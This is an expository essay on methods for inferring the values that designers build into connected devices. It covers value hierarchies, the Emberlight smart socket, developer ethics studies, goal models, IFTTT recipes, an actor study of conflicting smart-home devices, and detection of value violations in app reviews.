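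In October 2024 the City of Vienna announced that it would use value-based engineering to improve mein.wien, its online portal for residents, and that it aimed for at least one certification under the standard. A training provider has used the method to assess the introduction of new administrative software. In 2025 the FEASTS project published an ethical assessment that applied the method outside computing, to cultured meat and seafood. The same year, a European Defence Agency white paper on AI recommended the method for the design of all systems.

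These examples show that organisations find the method usable or promising, but none of them tests whether it leads to better products. A trial could have several teams design the same teddy bear, half of them with the standard and half without. Testers who did not know which teams had used the standard could then check who could hear the child through each bear.

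## Inferring values from design choices and developers' statements

Engineers who follow the IEEE standard record which value motivated each requirement. Most products have no such record, so an inspector has to infer the values from the finished design and any statements by its makers.

### The value hierarchy

A value hierarchy is a diagram with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Van de Poel proposed it in 2013 to help designers turn an abstract value into something they can build. One of his examples, which Delft Design for Values (2018) mentions, is housing for chickens. Animal welfare is the value, a norm is that the chickens should have enough living space, and a requirement might set a minimum floor area for each bird.

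IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* works through autonomy in the same way. Some of the norms require an action, such as choosing the option that supports users' autonomy, and others forbid one, such as steering users' decisions. The requirements include showing users all their options, with the pros and cons of each. Each step takes judgment rather than deduction. For example, somebody has to judge that a list of pros and cons is a good way to respect autonomy in this product.

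An analyst can also work upward from the design requirements, asking what purpose each one serves. Suppose a thermostat deletes its occupancy records after a day. The purpose might be to prevent anyone from reconstructing a resident's routine, and the purpose of that might be to protect privacy. Van de Poel points out that this method can reveal values the designers never stated.

Values are hard to infer from a design requirement because several values can lead to the same one. A landlord and a tenant may both want a thermostat that never lets the flat fall below 12 degrees, the landlord to protect the pipes and the tenant to protect her health. Van de Poel recommends looking for such agreements, because people who disagree about values can still settle on a design. But the better a team is at finding them, the less an outsider can tell from the design which values led to it.

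Sometimes a feature is more informative than the name of a value. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy and considers how each would affect a health app. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy is control, the app needs an interface where users can choose, and later change, who sees what. If privacy is contextual integrity, information should flow only where people find it appropriate, so the app might send records to a doctor but never to an employer. The app's settings may show which conception it follows even if its brochure promises only "privacy", which fits all three.

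Missing features are harder to interpret. A lighter car uses less energy, but saving weight makes it harder to include airbags. Someone who inferred the designers' values from a missing airbag might conclude that they did not care about safety, when they had cared about it but given priority to sustainability.

### Why the Emberlight socket needed a server

Emberlight, an American start-up, made a smart light socket that fitted between an ordinary bulb and its fixture and let people control the bulb from a phone. It raised over $300,000 on Kickstarter in 2014, and 270 Target stores later sold the product. In November 2017 it told customers that it was closing. CE Pro's *Perils of Being First* (2017) reprints the letter, in which the company explained that the sockets depended on other companies' servers, for which it paid a monthly fee. The remaining credit would last three or four months,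 and then the sockets would stop working.

Emberlight's socket uses cloud routing, meaning that commands to it travel through a server on the internet. IT University of Copenhagen's *Searching for moral reasoning in the IoT* suggests that Emberlight chose this design because it had to keep the socket cheap to survive against larger competitors. Renting servers spares a small firm much of the expense of storing data and securing its own machines. But other values could have led to the same choice.

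| Possible value or aim | Norm | How it could lead to cloud routing |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Keep the price within reach of ordinary buyers | Rented servers are cheaper for a small firm than its own |
| Remote access | Let people control their lights when they are out | A server can pass commands from a distant phone to the socket |
| The maker's survival | Reach the market before the money runs out | Rented servers are ready to use |
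| Simplicity | Don't make buyers install a hub | A server can do some of a hub's work |
| Security | Protect the data of people who use the socket | The company can guard the data in one place |

Several of these have some support. Automated Home's launch report, *Wi-Fi & Bluetooth LE Powered emberlight Smart Light Adaptor*, describes the cloud service as the way to control a bulb from around the world. The trade publication LEDinside noted that Emberlight emphasised its cloud storage, and wondered whether the company had learned from a rival whose bulbs had leaked Wi-Fi passwords.

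Low cost and survival may also belong on one branch. An analyst who asks what the low price was for could answer that it let poorer households afford the socket, or that it kept the company in business. The second aim would also serve customers, since everyone who bought a socket needed the company to survive. It is also unclear how much money the servers saved. If customers paid only once, every socket in use added to a monthly server bill.

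Remote access explains why Emberlight had a server, but not why someone in the same room needed it to control the lamp. The socket had Bluetooth, which could have let it work locally, although the Copenhagen researchers ask why the designers did not choose it. According to a copy of the maker's product description on the shopping site Desertcart, a nearby phone would control the socket directly, and the socket would use Wi-Fi only when the phone was farther away. Yet Quartz's *An internet of things flop means some connected lights won’t work anymore* reported that the cloud service had to process every command. SlashGear's *Emberlight Joins IoT Dead Pool As Its Smart Lighting Goes Dark* expected owners to ask why direct Bluetooth control could not continue after the closure.

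Perhaps the app had to check an account on the server before it would send a Bluetooth signal, or perhaps the direct connection never worked as the maker described. These explanations suggest different values, because an account check might protect the owner from intruders, while an unfinished feature might only show that the engineers ran out of time. We cannot tell from the finished socket which explanation is right, which illustrates Klenk's argument that we cannot infer intentions from objects.

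Further evidence could help decide between these explanations. Someone with a working socket could have disconnected the router and tried to switch on the lamp from a phone beside it. If the lamp came on, the server was probably there mainly for remote access. If it stayed dark, the analyst would need the company's records. A dated estimate showing that local control would have added several dollars to each socket would support the cost explanation, especially if the team chose the server soon afterwards. That explanation would look weaker if the team had chosen a server before anyone compared prices.

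An interviewer could ask the engineers what they would have done if one thing had been different. For example, would they have kept the server if local control had cost the same, or if customers had been happy to buy a hub? Engineers may misremember their reasons or make them sound better in hindsight, so their answers are more convincing when supported by an email from the time.

### How developers of connected devices reason

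The Copenhagen researchers belonged to VIRT-EU, a European project that studied how developers of connected devices deal with ethical questions. *Final Report* (Shklovski, Ustek-Spilda and colleagues, 2019) describes how the six partner organisations combined social media data with long periods of fieldwork. They also designed tools to help developers discuss ethics. They reviewed more than 70 existing tools for this purpose and found that very few addressed conflicts between values.

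*Engaging with ethics in Internet of Things* (Ustek-Spilda, Powell and Nemorin, 2019) describes fieldwork with start-ups in London, Barcelona, Geneva, Copenhagen and Belgrade. The researchers made more than 100 visits between 2016 and 2018. They went to meetups, product showcases and conferences, followed a programme for new companies, and interviewed developers, designers and entrepreneurs. They coded the material in three rounds, first for how people expressed ethics, then for their social surroundings, and finally for what they felt able to do.

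The last round produced three positions. "Disengaged" developers concentrated on money and keeping the business running, and doubted that ethics had any use beyond obeying the law. One founder of a connected sportswear company said she was interested in ethics, "but investors do not care about ethics, they care about actual products". "Pragmatists" adopted ethical principles in response to outside pressures, such as customers' demands or the risk of liability. "Idealists" tried to build their principles into products and businesses.

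Suppose three start-ups encrypt the recordings from their door cameras. The first does it because European data protection law requires suitable safeguards, the second because customers have begun to ask about it, and the third because its founders think nobody should be able to watch a family's front door. An analyst who inferred from the encryption that each company valued privacy would be right about the third and might be wrong about the other two. Ustek-Spilda and colleagues observed something similar after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation came into force in May 2018, when disengaged developers began to explain privacy as a matter of complying with the regulation.

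These findings come from small companies under unusual pressure, since people in the industry expect most start-ups to fail within two years of launch. Developers at a large manufacturer, with more lawyers and time, might reason differently.

### Manifestos and the meaning of durability

Fieldworkers kept coming across manifestos in which designers and developers called for better technology. In *Calling for a Revolution*, Fritsch, Shklovski and Douglas-Jones analysed 28 such documents, published in Europe between 2010 and 2017. They found them through online searches, interviews, fieldwork and a web form, which brought in five. Only seven were called manifestos by their writers. The others had typical features of a manifesto, such as the announcement of a crisis and a demand for change, or a list of directions for making "responsible" devices. Four of the 28 were about technology in general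 rather than connected devices.

Fritsch and colleagues read every document line by line and noted recurring concerns and proposals. They then looked for words that the documents' authors used with different meanings, such as "open". In a third reading, they looked for themes that a passage discussed without naming, such as control. The last two steps help anyone studying developers' statements, because a search for value words would make the authors seem to agree about openness and would miss some of what they wrote about control.

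Worry about devices becoming ubiquitous and invisible was a major theme, as were openness, sustainability and responsibility. Privacy and control came up in connection with these themes. Arduino, which makes electronics for people who build their own devices, warned that more connected products would create more opportunities for surveillance.

The Copenhagen researchers found that the manifestos treated durability very differently from people at large industry conferences, who discussed it as a matter of legal responsibility. People at the conferences asked what recourse a customer would have if a company closed while its product still needed updates. When a manufacturer had bought its software from another firm, that firm held the manufacturer liable if the product broke.

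Manifesto authors treated durability as a matter of sustainability. Software usually becomes obsolete before hardware does, so a product can become useless while all its parts still work. Several manifestos called for companies to align the two lifespans so that a product keeps working for as long as its hardware does. They also criticised firms that shortened product lifespans to sell replacements.

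Each view gives a different hierarchy for the Emberlight socket. If durability is about legal responsibility, a suitable norm is that customers should know who is liable. A clear contract might satisfy that norm, and the company could keep its server. If durability is about sustainability, the contract doesn't help, because customers would still throw away working sockets. The company would have to provide local control, or publish the software so that somebody else could run the service.

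The comparison shows that "durability" is not specific enough to go at the top of a hierarchy. An analyst who found the word in a company's documents would still have to ask what the company thought it owed a customer whose socket stopped working. The comparison concerns developers in general, so it does not show what Emberlight's designers thought. People also write manifestos to persuade, and those who write them probably care more about such questions than their colleagues do.

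### Reading values from goal models

Some projects leave better records of their aims. In *Identifying human values from goal models*, Iqbal, Taveter and colleagues (2023) studied Pharaon, a European project with 40 partners that develops digital services to help older people live independently. Its teams had interviewed and surveyed the services' intended users and drawn the results as goal models.

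These models contain three kinds of goal. A functional goal is something the system should do, such as "manage health". A quality goal describes how the system should do it, such as in a way that is easy to use. An emotional goal describes how a person in a certain role should feel. For example, the goal might be for an older adult to feel "empowered" and a relative to feel "informed". An analyst can therefore find part of a function's purpose written down in the model.

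Iqbal and colleagues randomly chose three of the project's six trial sites (in Italy, Slovenia and the Netherlands) and took six goal models from them. After practising together, five analysts separately matched the emotional goals to Schwartz's values, considering the role and function attached to each goal. An expert on Schwartz's theory then led a meeting where the analysts discussed their choices until they agreed.

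The models contained 46 emotional goals, which the analysts matched to values 79 times. Security accounted for 20 of these matches and self-direction for 15, together 44% of the total. Tradition had none. (The paper's discussion at one point lists universalism as the missing value, but the results record it twice.) The most frequent specific values were health and a sense of belonging, as one would expect from a project about the health and social lives of older people.

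The values that the analysts inferred from a feeling could depend on who had it, so the word for the feeling was not enough to go on. When an older adult wanted to feel informed about her health, they chose self-direction and security. When a relative wanted to feel informed about it, they chose benevolence and power, reasoning that a carer needs some control over people and resources.

Some of the matches are less convincing. For the goal that a professional carer should feel "aware" while managing someone's health, the analysts chose achievement, power and conformity. They included conformity because it covers honouring parents and elders, but the carer may only want to know whether a patient has taken his tablets. The analysts could assign several values to one goal and had to reach agreement, so it is not surprising that they found nine of the ten values. Iqbal and colleagues do not report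 how often the analysts agreed before their discussions, and they had not yet checked the values with the older people or their carers. Even a correct match would show only that a value was intended.

### Asking practitioners to rank their values

In *Measuring Human Values in Software Engineering*, Winter, Forshaw and Ferrario (2018) had practitioners rank value statements using a Q-sort, a method that the psychologist William Stephenson developed in the 1930s. Participants arrange statements on a grid from less to more important. An interviewer then asks about the arrangement, especially the statements at either end.

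The team first tried 57 of Schwartz's specific values, but these were too many and too vague for software engineers. They switched to his 19-value version and looked for matching statements in a draft code of ethics from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. Two researchers separately matched the code's 25 principles to Schwartz's values and agreed on 80% of them. The code had nothing for pleasure, stimulation, conformity or face, so the team wrote its own statements for these. The one for pleasure was about enjoying the process of developing software.

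Twelve practitioners, ten of them men, each sorted the statements with a current project in mind. The team then used factor analysis to look for people who had sorted the statements similarly. It kept the three patterns that each explained more of the variation than one person's sort would, and called them "prototypes".

| Prototype | Participants who matched it | Ranked high | Ranked low |
|---|---|---|---|
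| Intrinsically driven and socially concerned | 3 | The public good; creativity | Commercial success |
| Autonomous, nonconforming risk-taker | 2 | Taking risks; freedom of thought | Security of the software |
| Fun-loving and extrinsically driven | 3 | Fun at work; high quality | Commercial success; environmental issues |

Four of the twelve practitioners matched none of the prototypes, and the two or three who matched each one are too few to show how common it is. A low position on the grid does not necessarily mean that someone is indifferent to a value, because participants have to place some statements at the bottom. Winter and colleagues warn against using the prototypes without the interviews, since two people can give a statement the same rank but understand it differently.

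A Q-sort also captures a developer's priorities for a whole project, which may not explain a particular feature. In *Applying Human Values Theory to Software Evolution*, Wilson (2023) presents a later paper by Ferrario and Winter, who still count eliciting values systematically and tracking them over time among the field's problems.

### Publicity, disagreement and bought components

Makers have reasons to exaggerate their commitment to values. Ustek-Spilda and colleagues mention large technology companies that set up ethics boards and published guidelines, then dissolved the boards or passed responsibility to others. In its pitch to investors (Fundable, *Emberlight*), Emberlight claimed simplicity, security, reliability and affordability beyond anything the industry had seen. It also claimed to be the first smart lighting company to make security a top priority, but that claim is not evidence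 of how its engineers set priorities.

Publicity is more useful when an analyst compares what a company tells different audiences. Emberlight emphasised simplicity to investors, to shoppers and again in its closing letter, when it had nothing left to sell. The design is consistent with this, because buyers did not have to install a hub. This is fairly good evidence that the company intended the product to be simple, but it does not prove that simplicity was the reason for the server. The company did not say in its pitch or product description what would happen to buyers' sockets if it closed. Nobody may have thought about it, or somebody may have thought about it and preferred not to mention it.

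Developers may also lack the vocabulary to describe what they care about. *Towards a Human Values Dashboard for Software Development* (2021) describes interviews in which practitioners were shown 58 of Schwartz's specific values. The practitioners agreed that human values mattered, but they mainly understood those familiar in software engineering, such as privacy and security, and questioned others, such as "pleasure". An engineer who mentions only privacy and security in an interview may have designed for nothing else, or she may have had other aims that her profession has no common terms for.

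Members of a team can disagree as well. In the Q-sort study, two of the four participants who worked in public broadcasting matched the fun-loving prototype, and the other two matched none. They may not have been colleagues, but colleagues could easily differ as much. A press release or an interview with the founder alone is likely to hide such differences. It would be better to interview several engineers separately and read their arguments about particular changes to the software. If they had different reasons for the same feature, the analyst should record each reason.

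Sometimes a product has a feature that nobody on its design team chose. The makers of ORBneXt, a connected lamp, explain on the website of their supplier, Electric Imp, that they bought its platform to provide the internet connection. This let them concentrate on what users would see, "knowing that the back-end was in great hands". If a platform like this sends every command through its own servers, the lamp will do so too, even if its designers never discussed it. If an analyst asked them what the routing was for, they might say they didn't know, or make up a reason on the spot.

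The lamp's makers still chose the platform, and that choice points to saving time as a value. To explain the routing through a server, the analyst has to ask the supplier, which may have wanted to make updates easier or to keep customers paying. She should also ask whether the supplier offered a version that worked without the internet. If it did and the lamp's makers turned that version down, they chose to depend on a server.

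## Studying values in the connected home

A maker and its suppliers can explain how a device got its features, but they know much less about how people understand and use it at home. Owners form opinions about what a device is for, connect it to other products and override it when it annoys them. An inspector can learn something about values from each of these, though not always about the values the device embodies.

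### What people think devices stand for

*Attributing Values to Devices* treats ascribing values to electronic devices as a case of anthropomorphism, the habit of giving human qualities to things. One question in the study was whether people simply see their own values in the things around them.

The study found that people share ideas about which values particular devices stand for. With such shared ideas, a woman who cares most about security and a man who cares most about pleasure would agree that a door camera stands for security and a games console for pleasure. If people instead projected their own values, she would ascribe security to both devices and he would ascribe pleasure to both.

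These answers are therefore evidence of attributed values and little else. Suppose the maker of a door camera issued an update that sent its footage to advertisers. The camera would protect privacy less, but people who had not heard of the update would still describe it the same way. A scandal about a rival's cameras could also change what people said about this one, even if its software stayed the same.

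"Anthropomorphism" may also be too strong a word. *Emotional responses to human values in technology* (2022), a paper on conversational agents, says it is still debated whether users really anthropomorphise computers. Schwartz's values are goals that guide a person's life, so a participant who applies them to a camera has to reinterpret the question. The participant may mean that people buy cameras to feel secure, or may be thinking of the sort of person who owns one. An interviewer could find out by asking for an explanation.

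People's own values seem to affect how they feel about a device. *Do privacy and safety as values influence emotions* (2022) reports initial analyses of data from 643 people in the UK. The researchers measured participants' values with Schwartz's nineteen-value scale, plus privacy, and studied their emotions towards a smart home device. Some participants also received a cybersecurity warning that mentioned a consequence for either privacy or safety.

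The more participants cared about privacy, the weaker their positive emotions and the stronger their negative ones. Caring about personal security had no such effect, and the warning made no difference to either result. The researchers conclude that consumers think a smart device threatens their privacy but not their security, even after a warning. This conclusion goes a step beyond the data, because someone who cares about security might think that a device both protects her and exposes her to hackers, and her positive and negative feelings could then cancel out.

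The two studies are compatible. Two neighbours can agree that a door camera stands for security, while only the one who cares more about privacy dislikes it. The emotions study also gives a practical reason for classifying privacy and security separately. If the researchers had counted privacy as part of security, as software engineers tend to, they would have merged a value that predicted people's emotions with one that did not.

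### Smart features and the worries they raise

When people answer questions about a whole device, researchers cannot tell which part of it they have in mind. In *Strangers in the Room*, Seymour, Binns and colleagues (2020) surveyed 120 device owners in the UK to find out which features make a device "smart" in its owner's eyes. They surveyed 20 owners for each of six kinds of device: light bulbs, speakers, security cameras, televisions, kitchen appliances and thermostats. In pilot surveys, people had struggled with abstract questions about whether they trusted their devices or thought them intelligent, so the team asked more ordinary questions, such as how owners would describe the device to a friend.

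The team identified eight features in the answers: apps, voice control, an internet connection, remote control, sensing, responding, learning, and delegation, which means carrying out tasks for the user. They wrote each feature on a card and asked 15 interviewees to place each card beside pictures of devices that had that feature. The interviewees then said what would worry them about using each device, and whether adding or removing a card would help. They did the same for four stories, including one about parents who monitor their teenagers and one about a rented home where a landlord or another tenant had installed the devices.

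Privacy came up for every feature except delegation, which raised concerns about autonomy, transparency and behaviour that seemed uncannily human. The cards also showed that people sometimes fear the feature they bought the device for. When interviewees wanted to keep hackers out of a camera, they often reached for the internet card and then hesitated. One said that without a connection "that's the smartness gone". Others suggested devices that communicated only within the home. Local communication would also have kept Emberlight's sockets working after the company closed, so one design requirement could serve both privacy and durability.

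How a feature affected values such as privacy depended largely on who was using it. One interviewee liked to connect to her home camera while she was away and startle her boyfriend by saying hello. She thought this was fine between the two of them but agreed that a landlord who did it to a tenant would be violating the tenant's privacy. An inspector who recorded only "remote control works against privacy" would lose this distinction. Klenk's account of embodied value preserves it by requiring the inspector to specify the users and the conditions.

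The study is better for explaining how a feature raises a concern than for measuring how common the concern is. Privacy was especially likely to come up because Seymour and colleagues based the four stories on 35 papers, all of which mentioned it.

### What owners build with their devices

How people use their devices may be better evidence than what they say about them. IFTTT ("If This, Then That") is a web service that links products from different makers. Its users write rules called recipes, each with a trigger and an action, such as "if I leave my house, close my garage door." In *The Smart Home*, Harvey, Poorrezaei and colleagues (2020) analysed 13,905 public recipes that involved at least one smart home product. People had installed these recipes 1,144,094 times. The recipes formed a network of 253 services, both household products such as thermostats and outside services such as weather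 forecasts and email.

To find out why people wanted these links, two doctoral students in marketing coded the 1,170 recipes with at least 100 installations, which made up about 90% of all installations. They classed each recipe's benefit as utilitarian (a marketing term for practical help with everyday tasks, unrelated to the ethical theory), hedonic (delight or excitement) or transformative (personal or social well-being). They also coded whether the recipe worked in the background, gave users information or pushed them to do something. Before the students discussed their disagreements, their Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.76 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement.

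The coders classed 91% of the popular recipes as utilitarian, 7% as hedonic and 2% as transformative. Most worked in the background, and only 15 pushed the user to act. In a sample of 120 recipes with a single installation each, the hedonic share was higher, at 15%. People seem slightly more likely to build for fun when nobody else installs the recipe. One hedonic recipe turned all the lights orange for Halloween. Another recipe, called "Walk or BURN!!!", linked a step counter's daily goal to the thermostat, apparently to keep its owner uncomfortable until he had walked enough.

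These categories hide some of the values an inspector would look for. Harvey and colleagues describe a recipe in which a phone detects when its owner leaves for work and turns down the heating, which saves money and fuel. The scheme has no category for sustainability, so the saved fuel would probably count as a practical benefit. It also has no category for privacy, although the recipe reveals to a web service when the house is empty.

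An installed recipe is closer to realised value than an answer to a questionnaire, because somebody has at least set a device to do something. But the data do not show whether the recipe worked or whether its owner soon deleted it. The coders also had to infer people's purposes from short descriptions, and chose the most likely purpose when it was unclear. Many recipes, for example, only operate a WeMo Switch. Harvey and colleagues point out that the switch probably turns on a lamp or an air conditioner, but could also start music or a medical support system. The coders would have had to know the household to tell which value the switch served.

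It seems more accurate to treat a recipe as evidence of an intended value, with the owner as the designer. It may also be evidence of an embodied value. Someone who publishes a recipe passes on a new plan for using the product, and van de Poel counts this as redesign. A popular recipe could therefore change the values a thermostat embodies without any work by its maker.

Recipes can also help identify what a maker left out. In 403 of them, a product triggers itself or another unit of the same product. Some thermostats measure the room's temperature, send an alert over the internet, and then adjust the heating in response to their own alert. Harvey and colleagues interpret such loops as workarounds for design flaws. An analyst who had inferred the maker's priorities from the thermostat's features could use the loops to find something owners wanted but did not get.

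### Four devices and one set of window shades

Once people connect their devices, two of them can send opposite commands to a third. In *Dramatic Things*, Cila, Lupetti and colleagues (2025) describe someone who stays home on a very hot day to watch a film. Bright sunlight comes through the window, and four devices send commands to the shades.

| Device | Command | Reason | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
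| Television | Close | Sunlight causes glare on the screen | Comfort |
| Thermostat | Close | Closed shades keep the temperature stable | Sustainability |
| Flowerpot | Open | The plant needs direct sunlight | The plant's well-being |
| Security camera | Open | After a break-in on the street, outsiders should see that someone is home | Security |

An inspector who tested these products one at a time would find four respectable values and no faults. When used together, the products create a value conflict, in which serving one value undermines another. The shades cannot be both open and closed, so something has to determine which command takes effect.

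If the shades follow the latest command, their position will depend on which device sends commands most often, a priority that nobody chose. If the home's central software puts security first, one burglary may leave the owner watching films with glare on the screen for months. If the software follows the majority of commands, there is a tie, which a second flowerpot would break in favour of the plants. If it asks the owner, she can decide for herself but has to pause the film.

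Each of these rules ranks the values, but the inspector would not find the ranking in any of the four devices. She would have to look at the software that connects them, or watch what happens when their commands conflict. Even if the thermostat's own software always puts sustainability first, the home may not do so if the camera can override the thermostat.

The ranking may also matter only in certain conditions. On a cold, bright day, sunlight would help heat the room, so the thermostat would no longer conflict with the flowerpot over opening the shades. Even in the heat, security and comfort do not have to conflict. The camera's command serves the norm that the house should look occupied, and a lamp near the front door might satisfy that norm just as well. A value hierarchy is useful here because it prompts designers to look for another way to satisfy a norm before they decide which value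 to sacrifice.

### Actors who played smart products

To explore conflicts like this one, Cila and colleagues hired four professional actors for a session of about eight hours. Two design researchers and a philosopher of technology guided the session. The actors first answered interview questions as the products, partly to learn what each product could sense and do. They then improvised scenes in which one played the resident and the others played devices. Their props included a real thermostat valve and security camera, along with an ordinary curtain, flowerpot and coffee maker. The table summarizes the six situations they based the scenes on.

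| Situation | Values in conflict |
|---|---|
| A smartwatch keeps urging someone who is reading on the couch to reach 20,000 steps | Comfort and health |
| A laptop app urges someone to meet a deadline while the watch urges her to walk | Productivity and health |
| Someone comes home cold and wants more heat and a third coffee, but the thermostat stays below 20°C and the coffee machine allows two cups a day | Comfort against sustainability and health |
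| On a hot day, the thermostat closes the curtains and the flowerpot opens them | Sustainability and the plant's well-being |
| On the same hot day, the closed curtains leave the resident too little light to read | Comfort and the plant's well-being against sustainability |
| The resident closes the curtains against the glare, and the flowerpot and camera open them | Comfort against the plant's well-being and security |

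The actors tried several versions of each scene and discussed it with the researchers afterwards. Three of the researchers then coded the transcripts separately and grouped the results into three kinds of experience.

The scenes showed how residents experienced holding several values at once. In the coffee scene, the resident had set her own limit of two cups. She persuaded the actor playing the machine to give her a third, and then the watch began to beep about her heart rate. "You win one battle, and another starts immediately," she said, although she was arguing with her own wish to be healthy. In another scene, the resident ignored the thermostat and discussed a recent break-in with the camera. She explained afterwards that the break-in was more urgent, and that urgency differs from importance. An analyst who saw only a log of her choices might wrongly conclude that she always put security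 above sustainability.

Another was the experience of living with products that impose their values. When the actor playing the coffee machine refused the third cup, the resident protested that snow in April made the day exceptional. She later said that being unable to negotiate had bothered her more than going without coffee. Umbrello's *Sociotechnical Infrastructures of Dominion* describes a comparable real case. During a heatwave in the summer of 2022, owners of Nest thermostats in Colorado who had opted into a programme called AC Rewards found that they could not adjust the temperature of their homes. Like the resident in the scene, they had agreed to a limit in advance and then needed an exception.

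The remaining kind of experience was managing conflicts with and among the products. Residents usually first tried to switch the devices off, and some shouted or stormed out. Later they looked for compromises. One moved the flowerpot twice and bargained with the camera over a half-open curtain, then exclaimed, "this is MY home!" In a scene where the resident was away and no rule resolved the conflict, the thermostat and the flowerpot opened and closed the curtain until it broke. The actors playing devices also invented tactics, such as warming the room very slowly in the hope that the resident would give up.

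### Making values visible

Designers of smart homes often aim for value alignment, meaning that a product should act in line with its user's values. Cila and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a user's own values can conflict. The woman at the coffee machine wants to be healthy but also wants her coffee. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good either. If comfort and sustainability are on a par, a designer cannot work out the right balance once and build it into every thermostat. The resident has to consider what she cares about in her particular situation.

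The team therefore calls for value transparency. Products should communicate which values their designers considered and how well the products serve them, both before the sale and after installation. During one discussion, the actors suggested that the camera could explain that it was opening the curtains to keep the house from looking deserted. A resident who knew this could leave a lamp on instead. Without the explanation, she would probably unplug the camera.

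Transparency would also help with values that come from the manufacturer. Cila and colleagues mention features that collect data for profit or subtly influence users' choices, which people may notice only after long use. But manufacturers have little reason to announce such features, so an inspector would still have to check their disclosures.

The residents in the scenes were already tired of making conscious decisions about curtains and coffee, and constant explanations from four devices might tire them further. An explanation is also little comfort to someone who can't act on it, like the thermostat owners in Colorado. It seems better for devices to explain their actions when asked, or before doing something unusual, and to let the resident overrule them.

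### How far the findings generalise

A one-day session with four actors can show that a kind of conflict is possible and what might make it upsetting, but not how often it happens, especially since the researchers wrote the situations to provoke conflict and gave them no clear moral solution. It is also easier to plead with a person than with a coffee machine, and Cila and colleagues accept that using actors to play products probably encouraged residents to beg and threaten. The session was too short to show whether people would get used to their devices or grow to resent them.

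The team deliberately left out conflicts between residents, which are hard for software to resolve. In real homes, such as those of the families interviewed about energy management, these conflicts may matter more than those between a resident and a device such as a connected flowerpot.

The IFTTT data are much larger but not necessarily representative. All the installations came from people willing to automate their homes through one website, and other researchers had collected the data for a paper published in 2016. People may also keep their more personal recipes private, so the published ones could make owners look more practical than they are. Harvey and colleagues add that few health products were available on the service, which may explain why so few recipes concerned well-being.

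An inspector could use each kind of study to make up for what another lacks. To find out whether a thermostat that limits the temperature serves its owners' values, she could begin with a few improvised scenes to discover conflicts she had not thought of, and use a questionnaire to learn what buyers expect the thermostat to stand for. She could then ask some households for permission to record every time they overrode the limit over a winter. The log might show that a man turned the heating up at seven one evening, but not whether he was cold, had a guest or resented the limit. She would have to ask him, preferably that same evening, before he forgot.

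## Detecting values in reviews and developers' discussions

Owners' complaints in app stores and developers' public arguments about what to change contain traces of people's values. A researcher can ask a few dozen of a popular device's thousands of owners why they overrode it, but software can search far more reviews and discussions. Most of the studies cover phone apps, but the methods also suit connected devices, since owners often control a device through an app that they can review.

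### Counting value words in app reviews

Obie, Hussain and colleagues (2021), in *A First Look at Human Values-Violation in App Reviews*, searched Google Play reviews for signs that an app had violated one of Schwartz's values. They took the latest 2,000 reviews of each of eleven apps, including Minecraft, TikTok and the parking app PayByPhone, and all 607 available for a twelfth. Removing reviews of fewer than three words left 22,119.

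Two of the researchers built a dictionary of synonyms and antonyms for Schwartz's specific values, using an online thesaurus and the Merriam-Webster dictionary. They had first tried WordNet, a database of related words, but it gave "chair" as a synonym for "moderate". The dictionary covered 50 of the 58 values. The other eight, including "protecting the environment", are phrases for which the researchers could not find suitable single words. The method therefore cannot classify a complaint that a thermostat wastes gas as environmental.

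Software then corrected the spelling of each review, removed common words such as "this" and "is", and cut the rest down to their stems, so that "helped" and "helping" would match the same entry. For each value, it calculated what share of the review's words were on that value's list:

$$P_{(R,V)} = \frac{T_V}{T_R}$$

Here $T_V$ is the number of words in review $R$ that are on the list for value $V$, and $T_R$ is the total number of words in the review. The software assigned a value to a review if words on that value's list made up at least 5% of the review. Obie and colleagues chose this threshold so that one stray word would not be enough to assign a value, but it still is in a review of twenty words or fewer.

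Because a match does not show whether the reviewer is pleased or angry, the software also gave each review a sentiment score from −1 to 1, based on its emotional words. If a review matched a value and scored below 0.05 (negative or neutral), the software recorded a violation of that value.

Obie and colleagues recorded 5,851 value violations and report that 26.5% of the reviews contained one. Benevolence accounted for 35.3% of the violations and self-direction for 25.6%, while tradition and conformity had less than 1% each. The specific values violated most often were "helpful" (1,667), pleasure (876) and curiosity (792). The 26.5% may be slightly too high, because 5,851 is the sum of the violations in all the categories, so a review that described two violations would count twice.

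To check the method, two researchers labelled 709 reviews by hand. By their labels, 69% of the violations the software reported were correct (a precision of 0.69), and it found 83% of the violations they had found (a recall of 0.83). The false reports and missed violations partly cancel out. If both occurred at the same rate in all the reviews, the real number of violations would be about 4,860 (5,851 × 0.69 ÷ 0.83), which is 22% of the number of reviews. But the researchers divided the 709 reviews between them and checked only samples of each other's work, so most of the labels depend on one person's judgement.

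The published examples also raise doubts about what the software was counting. It recorded a violation of curiosity when someone could not "find" out how to delete notes, and a violation of obedience when a Minecraft player's "tamed" parrots began to sound like monsters. The large figure for benevolence is hard to interpret too, because someone who calls an app unhelpful may only mean that it doesn't work, not that its makers neglected her welfare. Some of these complaints do describe serious harm. One disabled driver could not find hospital parking with PayByPhone and could not walk far to pay for a ticket.

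### A squeaking privacy cover

To see how word counting could mislead the maker of a connected device, imagine that a man writes this review of his door camera:

> Privacy cover squeaks horribly every morning. I only keep this camera to see when my wife goes out.

After the software removes common words, about eleven remain, so the single word "privacy" makes up about 9% of them. "Horribly" makes the sentiment negative, so the software records a violation of privacy.

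The software reached the right label by accident. The man is complaining about a noisy cover, and "privacy" is only part of the component's name. His next sentence, about his wife, does describe a threat to privacy, but it contains no obvious word for it, and he is content with the arrangement. If he had written only that sentence, the software would have found nothing about privacy. A researcher who checked the label would count it as a success, while a developer who looked up the matching word would fix only the noise.

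### Complaints about dishonesty

Obie, Shahin and colleagues (2022) studied only honesty in *On the Violation of Honesty in Mobile Apps*. They added 214,053 reviews to those from the earlier study, for a total of 236,660 reviews of 713 apps, and searched them for 48 words related to honesty. The search found 4,885 reviews. One analyst read them all, a second checked the results, and they agreed that only 401 were complaints of dishonesty. More than nine in ten of the matches were therefore false positives, although the search did not use the earlier method's 5% threshold or sentiment score.

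The team built ten overlapping categories from the 401 complaints. The largest was unfair fees, with 106 complaints, followed by cheating systems (93), no service (64), false advertisements (55) and unfair cancellation or refund policies (48). The smaller categories included subscriptions that users had not knowingly agreed to. These categories are more useful to a developer than "benevolence", the value under which Schwartz places honesty, because the developer can see what to change when, for example, users complain that they can subscribe with one tap but have to visit a website to cancel.

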